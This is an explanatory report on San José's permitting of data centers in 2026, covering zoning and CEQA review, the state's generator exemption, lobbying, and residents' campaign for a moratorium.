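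The downtown data centers would stand very close to housing. At 300 South First Street, a 200-foot data center would share less than three acres with three 30-story towers containing 1,164 homes. The data center at 180 Park Avenue would be 299 feet high, the same height as the 28-story apartment tower beside it.

The applicant has submitted two designs for 323 Terraine Street, both with 345 homes. The main difference is that one has a nine-story parking garage, which could later become offices, and the other has a data center and underground parking. One permit would cover both designs, so the developer could choose the data center after the hearing.

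These permits require weaker findings in one respect, because the director does not have to find that a project will not harm the health, safety or welfare of people nearby. The director must still find that the buildings are compatible and that noise and other environmental effects will be acceptable for "adjacent property", but the closest neighbors would live on the same site as the data center. The council could protect them by limiting noise or generators in the site's zoning.

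### 300 Holger Way

A data center can require little public process when it goes into an existing building, as the most recent approval shows. On July 8, 2026, San José issued a *Special Use Permit* for 300 Holger Way, in North San José just south of Highway 237. The applicant, Holger Technology Partners, plans to put a data center in a 97,800-square-foot research building. The site has research buildings on three sides and a mobile home park to the southeast.

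A sign went up at the site on January 30. The city later mailed notices to owners and tenants within 500 feet, 200 feet more than the code requires, and posted the notice and staff report online. The permit's account of public outreach does not mention a community meeting.

The project needed no environmental study because the city applied CEQA's exemption for infill development, which means building on small sites within an urban area. The exemption has five tests:

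| Test | The city's reasoning for Holger Way |
|---|---|
| The project fits the general plan and zoning | The general plan allows data centers there, and the zoning allows them with this permit |
| The site is in the city, is no larger than five acres, and has urban uses around most of it | 4.86 acres in an urbanized area |
| The site has no value as habitat for endangered, rare or threatened species | No such habitat |
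| The project will have no significant effects on traffic, noise, air quality or water quality | Fewer employees than before, and only interior work |
| Utilities and public services can serve the site | Existing services are adequate |

The site is about 6,000 square feet under the size limit. The exemption also has exceptions, including one for significant cumulative impacts from similar projects in the same place. In the notice it filed with the state, CEQAnet's *SP25-029 and ER25-243 300 Holger Way Data Center Project* (2026), the city stated that none of these exceptions applied but did not explain why.

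The test on noise and air quality is the hardest for a data center to pass. This permit covers data racks and other interior work but no mechanical equipment or emergency generators, so the city concluded that the project would not cause substantial noise, vibration or air pollution. It used the same reasoning for its finding on neighbors' health and safety. If the owner later added diesel generators and rooftop cooling units, the city would need new evidence to support both conclusions.

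That is quite likely, because data centers normally need powerful cooling and backup power. The permit does not specify how much electricity the site will use. The three approved data centers on the city's list have maximum loads of roughly 170 to 250 watts per square foot. At that density, Holger Way would need about 17 to 24 megawatts, and equipment suited to a research building would probably not be enough. A much smaller data center might be able to use the existing equipment, but one of the permit's flood-protection conditions includes the words "there may be future equipment and utility upgrades."

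The permit excludes backup generators and requires the owner to get separate approval for them. That approval might not involve another hearing. The zoning code permits backup generators in every industrial zone if they meet the city's noise and air standards. The planning director can add them to an existing permit through an "adjustment", which requires no notice or hearing, and the director's decision is final.

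An adjustment must comply with the city's environmental rules, and the director can refuse it. Diesel generators would also need the air district's approval. CEQA generally prohibits agencies from dividing a project into parts to avoid studying the whole. But the city could still hold a hearing on a data center without generators, then approve the generators administratively, leaving residents of the mobile home park without a hearing on them.

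Holger Way is also missing from the city's July list. The list includes an application that Prologis filed on July 13, so the city updated it after approving Holger Way on July 8. Counting Holger Way, at least four data centers had city planning permits by then, one more than the list shows.

### Why Disk Drive counts as research and development

The city defines a data center by the owner's business. A building full of servers that a company uses for its own research is therefore not a data center, although an identical building rented to others would be. This explains how the city can list a 250-megawatt project at 5087 Disk Drive as research and development.

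The entry in the city's list does not name an applicant, and Google's site is also known by the address 5079 Disk Drive, but they are almost certainly the same project. Google asked PG&E for 250 megawatts at a site on Disk Drive, and the only project on that street in the city's list has the same capacity.

The definition is hard to apply to large technology companies. Microsoft and Google both use their servers for their own products and sell computing to other businesses, but the city classifies Microsoft's Alviso campus as a data center. The city also has limited means of checking a company's description, because developers don't have to disclose how they will use their servers.

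The permit a project needs depends partly on how the city classifies it. The zoning code permits research and development outright in three of the five industrial zones, so a new building for that use needs only a Site Development Permit there. According to the city's web page, large energy-use projects need a Special Use Permit, but both projects it lists in that category have applications for Site Development Permits or amendments to them.

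Google's project will still have a public hearing before the planning director. The director must consider its environmental effects, traffic, landscaping and appearance, but will not have to make the separate finding about neighbors' health, safety and welfare. That finding would normally apply if the city decided that the project was a data center, so the dispute over Google's description matters to neighbors.

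### Are approvals fast-tracked?

The PG&E agreement sets deadlines for supplying power, but the city's published information about it includes no deadlines for the planning director's permit decisions. A project can have a delivery date for power before it has a permit, or wait years for power after getting one.

Filing and approval dates give some indication of how quickly the city acts:

| Project | Filed | Approved | Time |
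|---|---|---|---|
| Great Oaks Boulevard | July 2015 | January 2017 | 18 months |
| Microsoft, Alviso | November 2019 | April 2025 | 5 years, 5 months |
| Fortune Drive | February 2022 | May 2023 | 15 months |
| Rue Ferrari (large energy-use project) | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months |
| Holger Way | Not on the list | July 2026 | 5 months from the posting of the sign |

Microsoft's case is not typical. Its application had stalled before the city resumed work on it, according to SFYIMBY's *Microsoft Data Center Approved by San Jose Planning Commission*. The city also postponed the planning commission's hearing from March 12 to March 26, 2025. The other data centers that required new buildings still took more than a year.

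Those three approvals all came before the July 2025 agreement with PG&E, so they cannot show whether the city has sped up since. The applications still under review in July 2026 are better evidence. By the end of that month, Orchard Parkway had been pending for three years and eight months, South First Street for 21 months, Terraine Street for almost 16 months, Trimble Road for 13 months and Park Avenue for nearly a year. None was moving noticeably faster than Great Oaks Boulevard or Fortune Drive had.

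These dates are imperfect evidence because a developer may cause a delay by revising its plans or failing to answer questions. The list may also give the date of a later submission, since the Trimble Road entry has a 2023 file number but a June 2025 filing date. Still, if San José had a fast track for large new data centers, so many probably wouldn't still be waiting.

Both quick approvals involved existing buildings. Rue Ferrari amended an earlier warehouse permit and took exactly three months, even though it added backup generators and cooling equipment for a site that can draw 49 megawatts. Holger Way avoided environmental study through an exemption open to any qualifying infill project. The city did not create either procedure for data centers, but both can produce a decision before most residents have heard of a project.

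A data center can open in an existing building without a groundbreaking, and the Rue Ferrari case shows that a large user of electricity can get its planning approval in three months. Councilmember David Cohen overlooked such cases when he opposed a pause in June 2026. According to San José Spotlight's *Advocates worry San Jose will fast track data centers*, he argued that data centers take years and do not go from proposal to groundbreaking in six months, which is true of new buildings.

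Garaffo's denial accurately describes the formal rules, but projects that face the same requirements can still move at different speeds. The six city posts that PG&E funds exist partly to streamline the approval and construction of projects. Extra staff can shorten the time between steps without removing any of them. The city's list does not include comparable warehouses and offices, so it can't show whether this gives data centers an advantage.

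The complaint about public notice is better founded. For large new projects, the city has held community meetings well before the decision but long after the application. Microsoft's meeting was in August 2023 (City of San José, *Community Meeting Agenda*, 2023), almost four years after the company filed and 20 months before approval. Orchard Parkway's was on Zoom in June 2024 (City of San José, *Community Meeting Agenda*, 2024), about a year and a half after filing.

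Talks about power can begin even earlier, by a year in Google's case, and a developer can spend heavily on engineering during that time. This supports the opponents' fear that a project will have too much momentum by the time they can comment, because a developer that has already paid for design and grid studies has more reason to resist major changes. It does not prove that the city has made up its mind, since the planning director can still refuse a permit.

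Pineda, the deputy city manager, promised in June that the city would create a website showing current and proposed projects and the stage of each. The list partly fulfills that promise, but it omits Holger Way, so residents can't rely on it to learn about proposed projects. To learn about Holger Way, a resident more than 500 feet from the site would have had to notice the sign, request a notice or search the city's permit database.

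Dash Leeds, of the Sierra Club's local chapter, feared that the standards themselves could "merely streamline the data center approval process" without protecting residents. Clear rules tend to make approval more predictable for developers who comply. Their effect on residents depends on how strict they are and how much discretion the city keeps to refuse a project that meets them.

### Who should decide

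The planning commission endorsed the standards in November 2026 but asked for one significant change, Chu reported. It wanted to take over the decisions itself.

The commission already decides on data centers that need a Conditional Use Permit, as it did for Microsoft. Its proposal would extend that role to projects like Holger Way and Silver Creek Valley Road, which now go to the planning director. The director works for the same city administration that recruits data centers, so residents may have more confidence in a commission outside it.

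The change would also affect appeals. The commission currently decides most appeals against the director's decisions, and its ruling is final. If it made the first decision instead, under the usual rules for a Conditional Use Permit, opponents could appeal to the council, and elected officials would have to take responsibility for disputed projects. Developers would face a longer and less predictable process, particularly for existing buildings.

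Moving the decision would not by itself widen the area in which neighbors receive notices or can appeal. The director could still allow generators to be added to an approved site without a hearing, unless the council changed that rule too. The director would also still decide on Google's project as long as the city classed it as research and development and the new rule covered only data centers. The council could adopt the standards with or without the commission's change.

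## The residents' campaign and the lobbying for the projects

The campaign began with complaints about secrecy. Ahead of the council's policy review on April 21, 2026, Ellina Yin organized a petition and letters to councilmembers. Local News Matters quoted her as saying that people deserved "the truth on the public record" about data centers, and that there had been almost no meaningful consultation. The petition drew about 800 signatures, fewer than one per thousand residents, but the anger at the meeting got officials' attention.

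The protest did not stop any project, but in May officials began working on uniform standards for data centers. On June 10 a committee of five councilmembers voted unanimously to have the city manager write them. Councilmember Domingo Candelas said the work was important "given the concerns that we're hearing", which is fairly direct evidence that residents had put the subject on the agenda. Mayor Matt Mahan and three councilmembers, who wrote the memo behind the vote, also wanted a flexible framework that would support economic growth along with responsible development.

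Opponents were wary of the standards. Marcos Espinoza of Alviso in Action told San José Spotlight that they were "a good step so far" but that the city might only be "checking the box". Yin said it was hard to trust a plan without details. Dash Leeds of the Sierra Club wanted the city to stop and let the community write the standards.

### From listening sessions to a pause

By August, many opponents were asking for a moratorium. Several spoke at a meeting of the council's rules committee shortly before the city's first listening session. Alice Kaufman of Green Foothills, a local environmental group, had written to councilmembers that developers would rush to apply before the standards took effect. The committee did not back a moratorium, but it advanced a proposal that partly addressed her concern. Under that proposal, staff would recheck pending projects against the new standards and renegotiate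 any development agreements that fell short. Another proposal would require developers to provide community benefits, such as money for affordable housing or public spaces.

Mahan opened the August 19 session by telling residents, "we are not here tonight to persuade you to be pro-data center". Most speakers opposed more data centers, worried about drought, the power grid and pollution near children. KTVU reported that officials gave no sign of considering a moratorium. The city did promise further meetings and small working groups, according to Govly's summary of the session, *CMO Data Centers and Large Energy Projects* (2026).

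The council then voted to rezone a former IBM property, which would allow data centers there, despite objections from numerous residents and the local Sierra Club chapter. The chapter described the decision in a September 10 post, *San Jose Considering Wave of AI Data Center Developments* (2026).

The October 15 meeting at City Hall was apparently the campaign's largest gathering. Gaines reported that hundreds of residents, faith leaders and youth activists attended. Many wanted the city to halt all data center approvals, according to KQED's *As San José Tries to Regulate Data Centers*. Four weeks later, Mahan and four councilmembers proposed the pause, and the council adopted it on November 17.

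Menconi wrote that the council acted "in the face of growing public pressure". The order of events supports that view, since officials had resisted a halt in both June and August. But the sponsors of the pause offered much less than residents had asked for. When they proposed it, KQED expected it to last only a few weeks.

Meanwhile, opponents were holding town halls in each council district. At the District 6 town hall on November 15, Councilmember Michael Mulcahy acknowledged that many people there would prefer an outright moratorium. He said he was not asking them to trust the process blindly: "I'm asking that you hold us to it." He left before residents commented and did not explain why the city had ruled out a longer halt.

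The next evening's meeting was at a yacht club in Alviso. The organizers invited Councilmember David Cohen, who represents the area, but he did not come. His office told The Santa Clara that it had hosted a listening session for Alviso and "met with numerous community groups and individuals during the past six months."

On December 5, protesters marched a mile from George Page Park to Equinix's data center on Great Oaks Boulevard. Focal News put the turnout at dozens, far below October's. One marcher, Irene Manzo Jacobs, lives about a mile from the site and had shopped nearby for years without knowing there were data centers there. State Assemblymember Ash Kalra asked why the city was in a hurry to finish before all the studies were done, according to The Santa Clara's *San Jose Residents March Against Data Centers* (2026).

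Two days later, Councilmember Pamela Campos asked the council to impose a 45-day moratorium, which would need eight votes. It is unclear whether the march prompted the request. The council was due to consider the moratorium and the standards on December 8.

### Who is in the campaign

People Over Data Centers, the coalition that held the town halls and the march, is led by Silicon Valley Youth Climate Action, a youth-led nonprofit that works on climate education and policy. Another member, Mothers Out Front, organizes mothers to protect the climate for their children. Both groups signed the April letter to the council, months before the town halls.

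Alviso in Action, which Espinoza founded with Jose Villa, has the most direct stake of any member in the largest projects. Its complaints are about the Alviso neighborhood and its history. When Google denied that its Disk Drive project was a data center, Espinoza called the company's lack of openness a "smack in the face" to a mostly Latino community that already lives with industrial pollution.

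A minister, a representative of the nonprofit Climate Resilient Communities, and June Zhao of a service employees' union also spoke at the march. This shows that they supported the march, but not that their organizations belong to the coalition.

The Sierra Club's Loma Prieta Chapter has worked alongside these groups while running its own campaign. Its conservation coordinator, Leeds, was the first to sign the April letter, which Green Foothills and the Santa Clara Valley Bird Alliance also signed. The chapter's staff have since attended protests and spoken to reporters. The chapter says a moratorium is needed to protect habitat, wildlife and local communities.

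Yin leads a different coalition, I Love San Jose. She has written a 12-step plan for activists in other cities, which the blogger Deepak Puri promoted in *Data Center Resistance Activist 12 Step Handbook* (Puri, 2026). He wrote that San José had already approved 1.6 million square feet of data centers "with almost no public process". The area is about right, because it matches the total for the three approved data centers on the city's list plus Holger Way. The claim about public process is too strong, since Microsoft's project, for example, had both a community meeting and a planning commission hearing.

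Puri and the Sierra Club kept saying that the city had 34 projects in its pipeline, a count that may include data centers already operating. In September the Sierra Club chapter complained that the city had not disclosed details of the "vast majority" of them. Officials could settle the matter by publishing a list of every project they are discussing with developers, including those not yet at the permit stage.

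### What the groups want

The most detailed statement of demands is still the April 20 letter from Sierra Club and its four partners. They asked the city to:

- pause the processing of all data center proposals, and related planning, until it had completed "robust, equitable, and inclusive community outreach";
- tell residents about every data center in the pipeline;
- analyze the health, financial and environmental risks of the projects, both separately and together;
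- go into each affected neighborhood with information in several languages;
- carry out a thorough CEQA review of every project, even where state law does not require one;
- commit to adequate mitigation of any harm to health or the environment.

They also wanted communities to have "the right to say no to data centers." They argued that council meetings were not enough because many people have to work at those hours and cannot comment remotely.

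Opponents agree that the city should stop approving projects for a time, but they have given different conditions for starting again:

| Who | When | What should stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five groups | April | Processing and planning of all data centers | The city completes its outreach |
| Speakers at the first listening session | August | New data center projects | The city finalizes its rules |
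| Sierra Club chapter | September | AI data centers | No end date given |
| Linda Hutchins-Knowles, Mothers Out Front | November | Data center approvals | The city studies cumulative impact, consults widely and strengthens the standards |
| Residents and environmental advocates | December | Data centers and large energy projects | The city completes a study of cumulative health impacts |
| Espinoza, Alviso in Action | December | Data center approvals | Families have had time to examine the standards and take part |

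The December demand for a health study comes from Focal News' *San José Council to Vote on Data Center Rules After Intense Lobbying* (2026).

The pause halted approvals until the council voted on the rules, which came closest to what speakers had requested in August. It did not satisfy the many opponents who by November wanted a study first. Supporters of the projects could fairly say that opponents were now demanding more, although the April letter had already asked for a combined study without making the pause depend on it.

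A moratorium on AI data centers would be hard to enforce because the city does not know which data centers run AI. A moratorium on all data centers would not cover Google's project, which the city does not currently classify as a data center, unless it also included large energy projects.

The groups also say the draft standards are too weak. Deborah York, the Alviso resident who wants a combined study, said the city should have brought in scientists first. Espinoza said he and Villa had raised concerns at many meetings but had seen none of their feedback in the drafts. Mani Bekele, youth director of Silicon Valley Youth Climate Action, said at the march that the city's deals with AI data center companies "don't even benefit the city". That claim overlooks the modest taxes from sites such as Equinix's.

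### Why the mayor and David Cohen want the projects

Mahan argues that the projects would bring revenue and jobs, and that San José can regulate the industry better than other places would. He said in the summer that the city should not "bury our heads in the sand" and push new industries to states with weaker environmental protections. He also opposed unfettered growth and has described the proposed standards as among the strictest anywhere.

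The argument about other states is stronger on climate than on local health. If a company would otherwise build where electricity is dirtier, refusing it in San José could raise total emissions. But a refusal would also spare the people of Alviso the exhaust from the project's generators. For them, the question is whether the standards and the city's share of the money make up for living near the projects.

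Mahan and several councilmembers have tried to answer that with fees on future projects. In a joint statement quoted in Focal News' *San Jose Council to Decide on Landmark Data Center Rules* (2026), they promised to invest the money in the city's neighborhoods to lower energy bills and make housing more affordable. This investment would benefit San José in particular, unlike a general cut in PG&E's rates.

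David Cohen helped write the memo that led to the standards, but he opposed a halt while staff drafted them. In June he said it made little sense for economic development to stop working with companies considering projects. In August he told San José Spotlight that an immediate moratorium could cause major disruption for uncertain benefits. He said developers wanted to use the cleanest technology, and that the city was already asking them to follow what the standards would eventually require.

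City officials added that applications filed in August were unlikely to win approval before the standards were ready. Kaufman replied that, if so, a moratorium would not harm developers and would reassure residents. She had some reason to worry that projects would be approved before then. The city approved Holger Way on July 8, four weeks after the committee ordered the standards, but that was a modest project in an existing building, and the applicant had begun the process months earlier.

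### What companies and unions have at stake

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, wants cities to negotiate rules with companies instead of stopping development. Its spokesperson, Khara Boender, said moratoriums discourage investment and signal that a community is "closed for business". Even a short halt could be costly for developers that have already paid for engineering work.

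Google and Prologis have more specific interests, since both have large projects awaiting city decisions. New standards could make those projects more expensive, but could also clarify what the city expects.

In November, Mahan and his allies on the council were drafting rules that would require union labor, according to Focal News' *San Jose Moves to Halt New Data Centers* (2026). Such a requirement would give building trades unions a reason to support both the standards and the projects, while a long moratorium would delay the construction work.

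Organized labor is somewhat divided, however. The protesters in December wanted stronger labor and environmental standards, and Zhao's union represents service workers, who have less to gain from construction.

### Lobbying at City Hall

Companies and unions made much of their case in private. Joseph Geha and Guy Marzorati of KQED reviewed San José's lobbying records for the second half of 2026 and found that lobbyists discussed data centers and large energy developments with officials more than any other subject. The lobbyists wanted to shape the standards or win approval for projects.

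According to Focal News' *San José Council to Decide Data Center Rules After Record Lobbying Surge* (2026), which appears to summarize KQED's review, lobbyists reported 264 contacts with city officials about data centers or large power projects between June 28 and November 28. That is about 12 a week and nearly 38 percent of all the contacts they reported. Housing developments accounted for 193 contacts.

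These were the officials they contacted most:

| Official | Position | Reported contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Manuel Pineda | Deputy city manager in charge of data center programs | 32 |
| Vincent Rocha | Senior adviser to the mayor | 24 |
| Matt Mahan | Mayor | 14 |
| David Cohen | Councilmember for Alviso | 14 |

Prologis's lobbyists had more than a dozen meetings and calls with Pineda, over a third of his total. Some of that contact may have been ordinary business, since the city chose Prologis as its negotiating partner for the Alviso land. Google's representatives met several times with Mahan and councilmembers about the Disk Drive project.

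Jean Cohen, who directs the South Bay Labor Council, a federation of local unions, met with Mahan and nine of the ten councilmembers during the fall to discuss data centers and local hiring. Mahan and the council would vote on the standards.

The records show extensive lobbying, but they are a limited guide to its influence. A brief call can count as a contact just as a long meeting does, and the totals do not include what anyone requested or whether officials agreed. The figures compare data centers with other subjects over the same five months, not with earlier years, so they do not establish the Focal News headline's claim that the lobbying set a record.

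The count also covers only lobbyists, so it probably leaves out most meetings with volunteers, such as those David Cohen's office mentioned. Residents did have some access to officials, but at recent council meetings on data centers each speaker had one minute, and Jacobs said she had seen staff cut off older people who spoke slowly. A company's lobbyist could go back to officials repeatedly and discuss the wording of a rule in detail.

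Mahan defended the private meetings. He said officials should record them on public calendars, but that environmental groups, unions and others needed to be able to bring lawyers and technical experts to explain complicated concerns. This is a reasonable case for meetings about technical rules. It would be more convincing if the city also published what each group asked it to change, so that residents could compare the requests with successive drafts.

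Davina Hurt, who directs government ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, said residents should be able to see "who was in the room and why". She also urged elected officials to weigh the substance of what people told them, not how often they heard it or how much money was behind it.

### The charge about donations

Some opponents accuse the mayor of serving his donors. The opinion article *Don't let San Jose's mayor sell out the city* (Brammer, 2026) links the standards to Mahan's "corporate donors" in its headline. Published the day before the scheduled vote, it argues that residents would be asked to sacrifice their health, environment and rights under the standards.

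The lobbying figures cannot confirm this allegation, because they count contacts, not campaign contributions. Mahan's campaign filings could show whether data center companies, their executives or construction unions gave him money, and when. Even a large donation would not prove influence on the standards, since companies often support politicians who already agree with them. Evidence that the drafts were changed at a donor's request, against the advice of city staff, would be stronger.

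### What residents as a whole think

Neither the groups' letter nor the city's public statements cite a poll of San José residents, so it is not known what most of them think. Opponents at the meetings are numerous and persistent, but people who feel strongly are the most likely to attend. In a city of almost a million, hundreds of opponents could represent the views of a majority or a small minority. Officials who support the projects have no better evidence that residents agree with them.

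Opinion elsewhere suggests that the opponents may have wide support. *Model or Cautionary Tale?* (Mojadad, 2026) describes national opinion of AI data centers as overwhelmingly negative. CalMatters reported that polls showed voters turning sharply against data centers, and State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote two bills on the subject, described the concern as bipartisan. But a voter who dislikes data centers in general might accept one that paid for local services, or might want strict rules without a moratorium. A useful local poll would have separate questions about those choices and include enough Alviso residents to compare their answers with the rest of the city's.

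## Environmental review and the demand for a cumulative study

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires the environmental impact report for a large project to consider other nearby projects. Deborah York and other Alviso residents want a single study of all the projects to be finished before the city decides on the next one.

### From initial study to impact report

CEQA applies when a public agency uses its judgment to approve a project, but not to ministerial approvals, in which officials only check a plan against fixed rules. KPBS (2026) reported that a developer in Imperial County, in the far south of California, was openly trying to design a data center project that would need only ministerial approval, to avoid the review. San José's data center permits do involve judgment, so CEQA applies unless a project qualifies for an exemption, as Holger Way did.

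For other projects, the agency in charge of the review, called the lead agency, usually begins with an initial study. This is a checklist of possible effects on air, water, wildlife, noise, traffic and other subjects. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the project would have no significant effect, the agency issues a short negative declaration.
- If changes to the project would clearly make every effect less than significant, it issues a mitigated negative declaration, which lists those changes.
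- If there is substantial evidence that a significant effect might remain, it must prepare an environmental impact report.

Not every data center needs a full environmental impact report. For example, San José proposed a mitigated negative declaration for a building of about 233,000 square feet that STACK planned at 2001 Fortune Drive before its larger project on the same street.

The lead agency starts an impact report by issuing a notice to ask the public and other agencies what the report should cover. It then publishes a draft, normally takes comments for at least 45 days, and answers them in a final report. The report must describe alternatives to the project and ways to reduce its effects.

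CEQA allows an agency to approve a project even if significant effects remain after the agency has required every feasible measure to reduce them. The agency must adopt a statement of overriding considerations, in which it explains why the project's benefits outweigh the harm. San José could cite tax revenue or jobs, for example. Opponents can challenge the review in court, but they usually have only 30 days after the agency files notice of its decision.

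### When the state takes over the review

The state does not approve data centers themselves, according to the California Energy Commission's *Data Centers*, a web page on the commission's current role. Its authority covers only their generators and depends on the combined capacity:

| Capacity of the generators | Who reviews and decides |
|---|---|
| Under 50 MW | The city, with an air district permit for the engines |
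| 50 to 100 MW | The commission studies the project and can exempt it from state licensing; the city and air district then decide on permits |
| Over 100 MW | The commission must license the generators |

These limits were still in force in 2026, despite efforts to change them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1298* (2024) proposed to amend the exemption for data centers. The news outlet Capital & Main reported that the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, an industry association, sponsored a bill to expand the exemption, which may have been the same bill.

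The name "small power plant exemption" is misleading, because the developer doesn't need a state license but must still go through CEQA review. The commission becomes the lead agency and studies the whole data center, including the buildings. To grant the exemption, it must find that the generators' capacity is no more than 100 megawatts and that the project will cause no substantial harm to the environment or to energy resources.

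Under ordinary CEQA review, a city can approve a project with significant effects if it explains why the benefits outweigh them. The commission cannot grant an exemption on that basis, so developers have a strong reason to accept whatever measures would bring the effects below the threshold.

After an exemption, the city becomes a "responsible agency". It can still refuse a permit or add conditions, but it normally relies on the commission's report instead of writing its own.

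### Great Oaks South: how the state counts megawatts

San José approved a data center on Great Oaks Boulevard in early 2017, but Equinix redesigned the project instead of building that version, and applied to the state for an exemption in March 2020. The California Energy Commission's *Great Oaks South Backup Generating Facility Small Power Plant Exemption* (2021) shows how the commission measured the generators.

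The site's 36 large generators and three small ones have a combined peak rating of 118.5 megawatts, which is over the limit.

The commission instead counted 99 megawatts, the most the data center could use. That figure covers the servers, the cooling they would need on the hottest and most humid day, and the building's other equipment. The generators would not be connected to the grid, so they could supply only what the building used. The additional engines are spares in case others fail.

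The state's regulation on generating capacity was written for turbines, but the commission applied its principles to engines. The regulation does not let an operator qualify by promising to run a plant below full output. The commission reasoned that a permanent physical limit is different from such a promise, and that the site's electrical equipment would impose one.

This probably made no difference at Great Oaks South, though opponents might see it as a loophole. The 3.25-megawatt rating is a short-term peak, and each large engine can produce only 2.5 megawatts continuously. Running continuously, the whole set would supply 91.5 megawatts, which is also under the limit.

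The commission attached two conditions. Equinix cannot change the site in a way that raises demand above 99 megawatts without going through the state's process for amending a project. It also cannot send power from the generators to any other property without the commission's written approval.

The review took almost 21 months:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 19, 2020 | Equinix's subsidiary applies |
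| October 23, 2020 | Staff announce an environmental impact report |
| November and December 2020 | Public meetings on what to study |
| May 21, 2021 | Draft report |
| July 28, 2021 | Final report |
| September 21, 2021 | Evidentiary hearing, with witnesses |
| December 8, 2021 | The commission grants the exemption, 5–0 |

Few people took part, although the commission advertised the application in English, Spanish and Vietnamese newspapers. Only one member of the public commented on the draft before the deadline, and nobody from the public spoke at the September hearing. The main opponent, Robert Sarvey, joined the case as a formal party and argued that the report had not properly studied the air pollution from running the generators in an emergency, either alone or together with other sources. Equinix tried to have his testimony struck from the record, but the commissioners in charge of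 the case refused. The full commission still concluded that the project would cause no significant harm.

### Why so many projects stop just short of 100 megawatts

The exemption "partly explains" why every existing data center in California uses less than 100 megawatts, according to *Data Centers in California* (2026), a fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group. By April 2026, 19 data centers had applied to the commission for backup plants of 50 to 100 megawatts, and 15 had approval. The 19 data centers' average peak demand was 92 megawatts, close to the limit.

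The projects in San José fit the same pattern:

| Site | Maximum demand | Position under the state rule |
|---|---|---|
| Great Oaks Boulevard (Equinix) | 99 MW | Exempted in December 2021 |
| Alviso-Milpitas Road (Microsoft) | 99 MW | Exempted in July 2022 |
| Silver Creek Valley Road (Prologis) | 99 MW | In the range for an exemption |
| Orchard Parkway (Microsoft) | 97.8 MW | Exemption under review |
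| Trimble Road (Goodman Group) | 97.3 MW | In the range for an exemption |
| Fortune Drive (STACK) | 91 MW | Applied for an exemption |
| Rue Ferrari | 49 MW | Just below the 50 MW threshold |
| Alviso wastewater land (Prologis) | 396 MW in four data centers | Depends on how the commission groups the generators |
| Disk Drive (Google) | 250 MW | Depends on the type and capacity of its backup power |

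The Orchard Parkway figure, which the city's list omits, comes from the California Energy Commission. STACK's application appears in CEQAnet's *STACK Trade Zone Park*.

Microsoft's figures for Alviso are the best local evidence that the rule influences design. The company expects the site to use 77 megawatts but set the maximum at 99, which leaves nearly as much room for growth as the exemption allows. Rue Ferrari's 49 megawatts may also reflect the lower threshold, although the applicant could have chosen that size for other reasons.

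The limit applies to generators, so a larger data center is legal if it gets a state license or uses a different kind of backup. Google's site would not qualify for the exemption if fuel-burning generators could supply all 250 megawatts, whether the city called the building a data center or a research facility. Google could avoid a state license by using batteries or by backing up only part of its load.

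Prologis's plan for Alviso is less clear. Its four data centers average exactly 99 megawatts each, which suggests that the company might seek four exemptions. The commission would have to decide whether generators on neighboring plots are one power plant or four. Even if it decided they were four, separate environmental studies of one campus would be hard to justify, because CEQA defines a project as "the whole of an action".

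### Microsoft's site in Alviso

Microsoft applied for its exemption for a data center at 1657 Alviso-Milpitas Road in November 2019. The California Energy Commission published its *San Jose Data Center Draft Environmental Impact Report* (2021) two years later and certified the final version on July 13, 2022. The draft has 21 chapters on environmental topics, including one on environmental justice, which CEQA does not require it to cover.

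Staff found that the project could have significant effects in seven areas, all of which they expected mitigation to reduce below the threshold:

- air quality
- wildlife and habitat
- cultural and tribal resources
- fossils
- greenhouse gases
- hazardous materials
- transportation

They concluded that its effects on energy, noise, water and utilities would be less than significant without mitigation.

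Many of the requirements concern wildlife, because the site was 64.5 acres of undeveloped land. Biologists must search for burrowing owls twice before construction and keep workers at least 250 feet from any active nest. Microsoft must also pay a regional conservation fund for lost owl habitat. The rate for nesting habitat was then $60,825 an acre, or about $3.9 million if it applied to the whole site.

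The main air quality measures during construction were dust and exhaust controls. Once the generators are running, Microsoft must offset their nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, through the air district's permit process. Offsets usually fund reductions elsewhere in the region. That makes sense for smog, which spreads widely, but it may not reduce the exhaust that reaches homes in Alviso.

The generators could run many more hours a year than those at Great Oaks South. In April 2025 the Bay Area Air Quality Management District's *Notice of Determination* (2025) authorized 140 gas generators for one of the two buildings. Each may run up to 50 hours a year for testing and up to 459 more under a PG&E program that pays large customers to use less grid power when supplies are short, for a total of up to about 21 days. At Great Oaks South, Equinix proposed a limit of 20 hours a year for testing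 and maintaining each diesel engine. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the state to keep fossil-fueled backup generators out of such programs.

### What changed in 2025

After the 2022 report, the city asked Microsoft to change the roads and utilities around the site, and Microsoft changed parts of the data center. The new plans included extending McCarthy Lane, widening Zanker Road to include bike lanes and sidewalks, adding pipes, and moving the visitor center at the neighboring water purification plant. The work outside the data center site covered about 6.7 miles of roads and utility lines.

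The city studied these changes in an addendum, the simplest way to update an impact report. An agency can use one if the changes would not cause new significant effects or make known ones substantially worse. It does not have to publish an addendum for comment, but the planning commission considered this one at a public hearing. The commission approved the project on April 9, 2025.

The official records of the result seem inconsistent. In a notice attached to the Santa Clara County Clerk-Recorder's *CEQA Filing Cover Sheet* (2025), the city stated that the project would not have a significant effect on the environment, but the CEQAnet entry for the same decision is marked "Yes" for a significant effect. The "Yes" is probably a clerical error, because the entry also shows that the city did not adopt a statement of overriding considerations, which it would have needed if significant effects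 remained.

Other agencies have continued to rely on the 2022 report. The air district used it for the diesel engines it authorized in May 2026. By then the district had authorized only 140 of the 224 gas generators and still had to decide on the rest. In July, the regional water agency, Valley Water, used the report to approve the changes at its visitor center, according to CEQAnet.

### What CEQA requires on cumulative impact

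An impact report must consider a project together with past, present and probable future projects. The lead agency can either list the other projects that would add to the same effects or use the growth forecasts in an adopted plan, such as the city's general plan. The second method works poorly if the plan predates the rise in demand for data centers.

An agency that uses a list of projects has to decide which future ones are probable. Agencies commonly include those with an application on file when the review begins, and leave out those still under discussion. They also choose a different area for each kind of effect. For traffic, they might list projects that use the same intersections, but greenhouse gases have no natural local boundary.

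As a result, the order in which developers apply affects what each report covers. Microsoft's 2022 report could not have included the Prologis and Google projects in Alviso, which emerged more than two years later. Google's review should include Microsoft's project but might leave out Prologis's, because Prologis had not applied for a permit. The council's decision to negotiate with Prologis and PG&E's commitment to supply the campus are good reasons to include it. Prologis's report should cover all three projects, but by then the city may have approved the other two.

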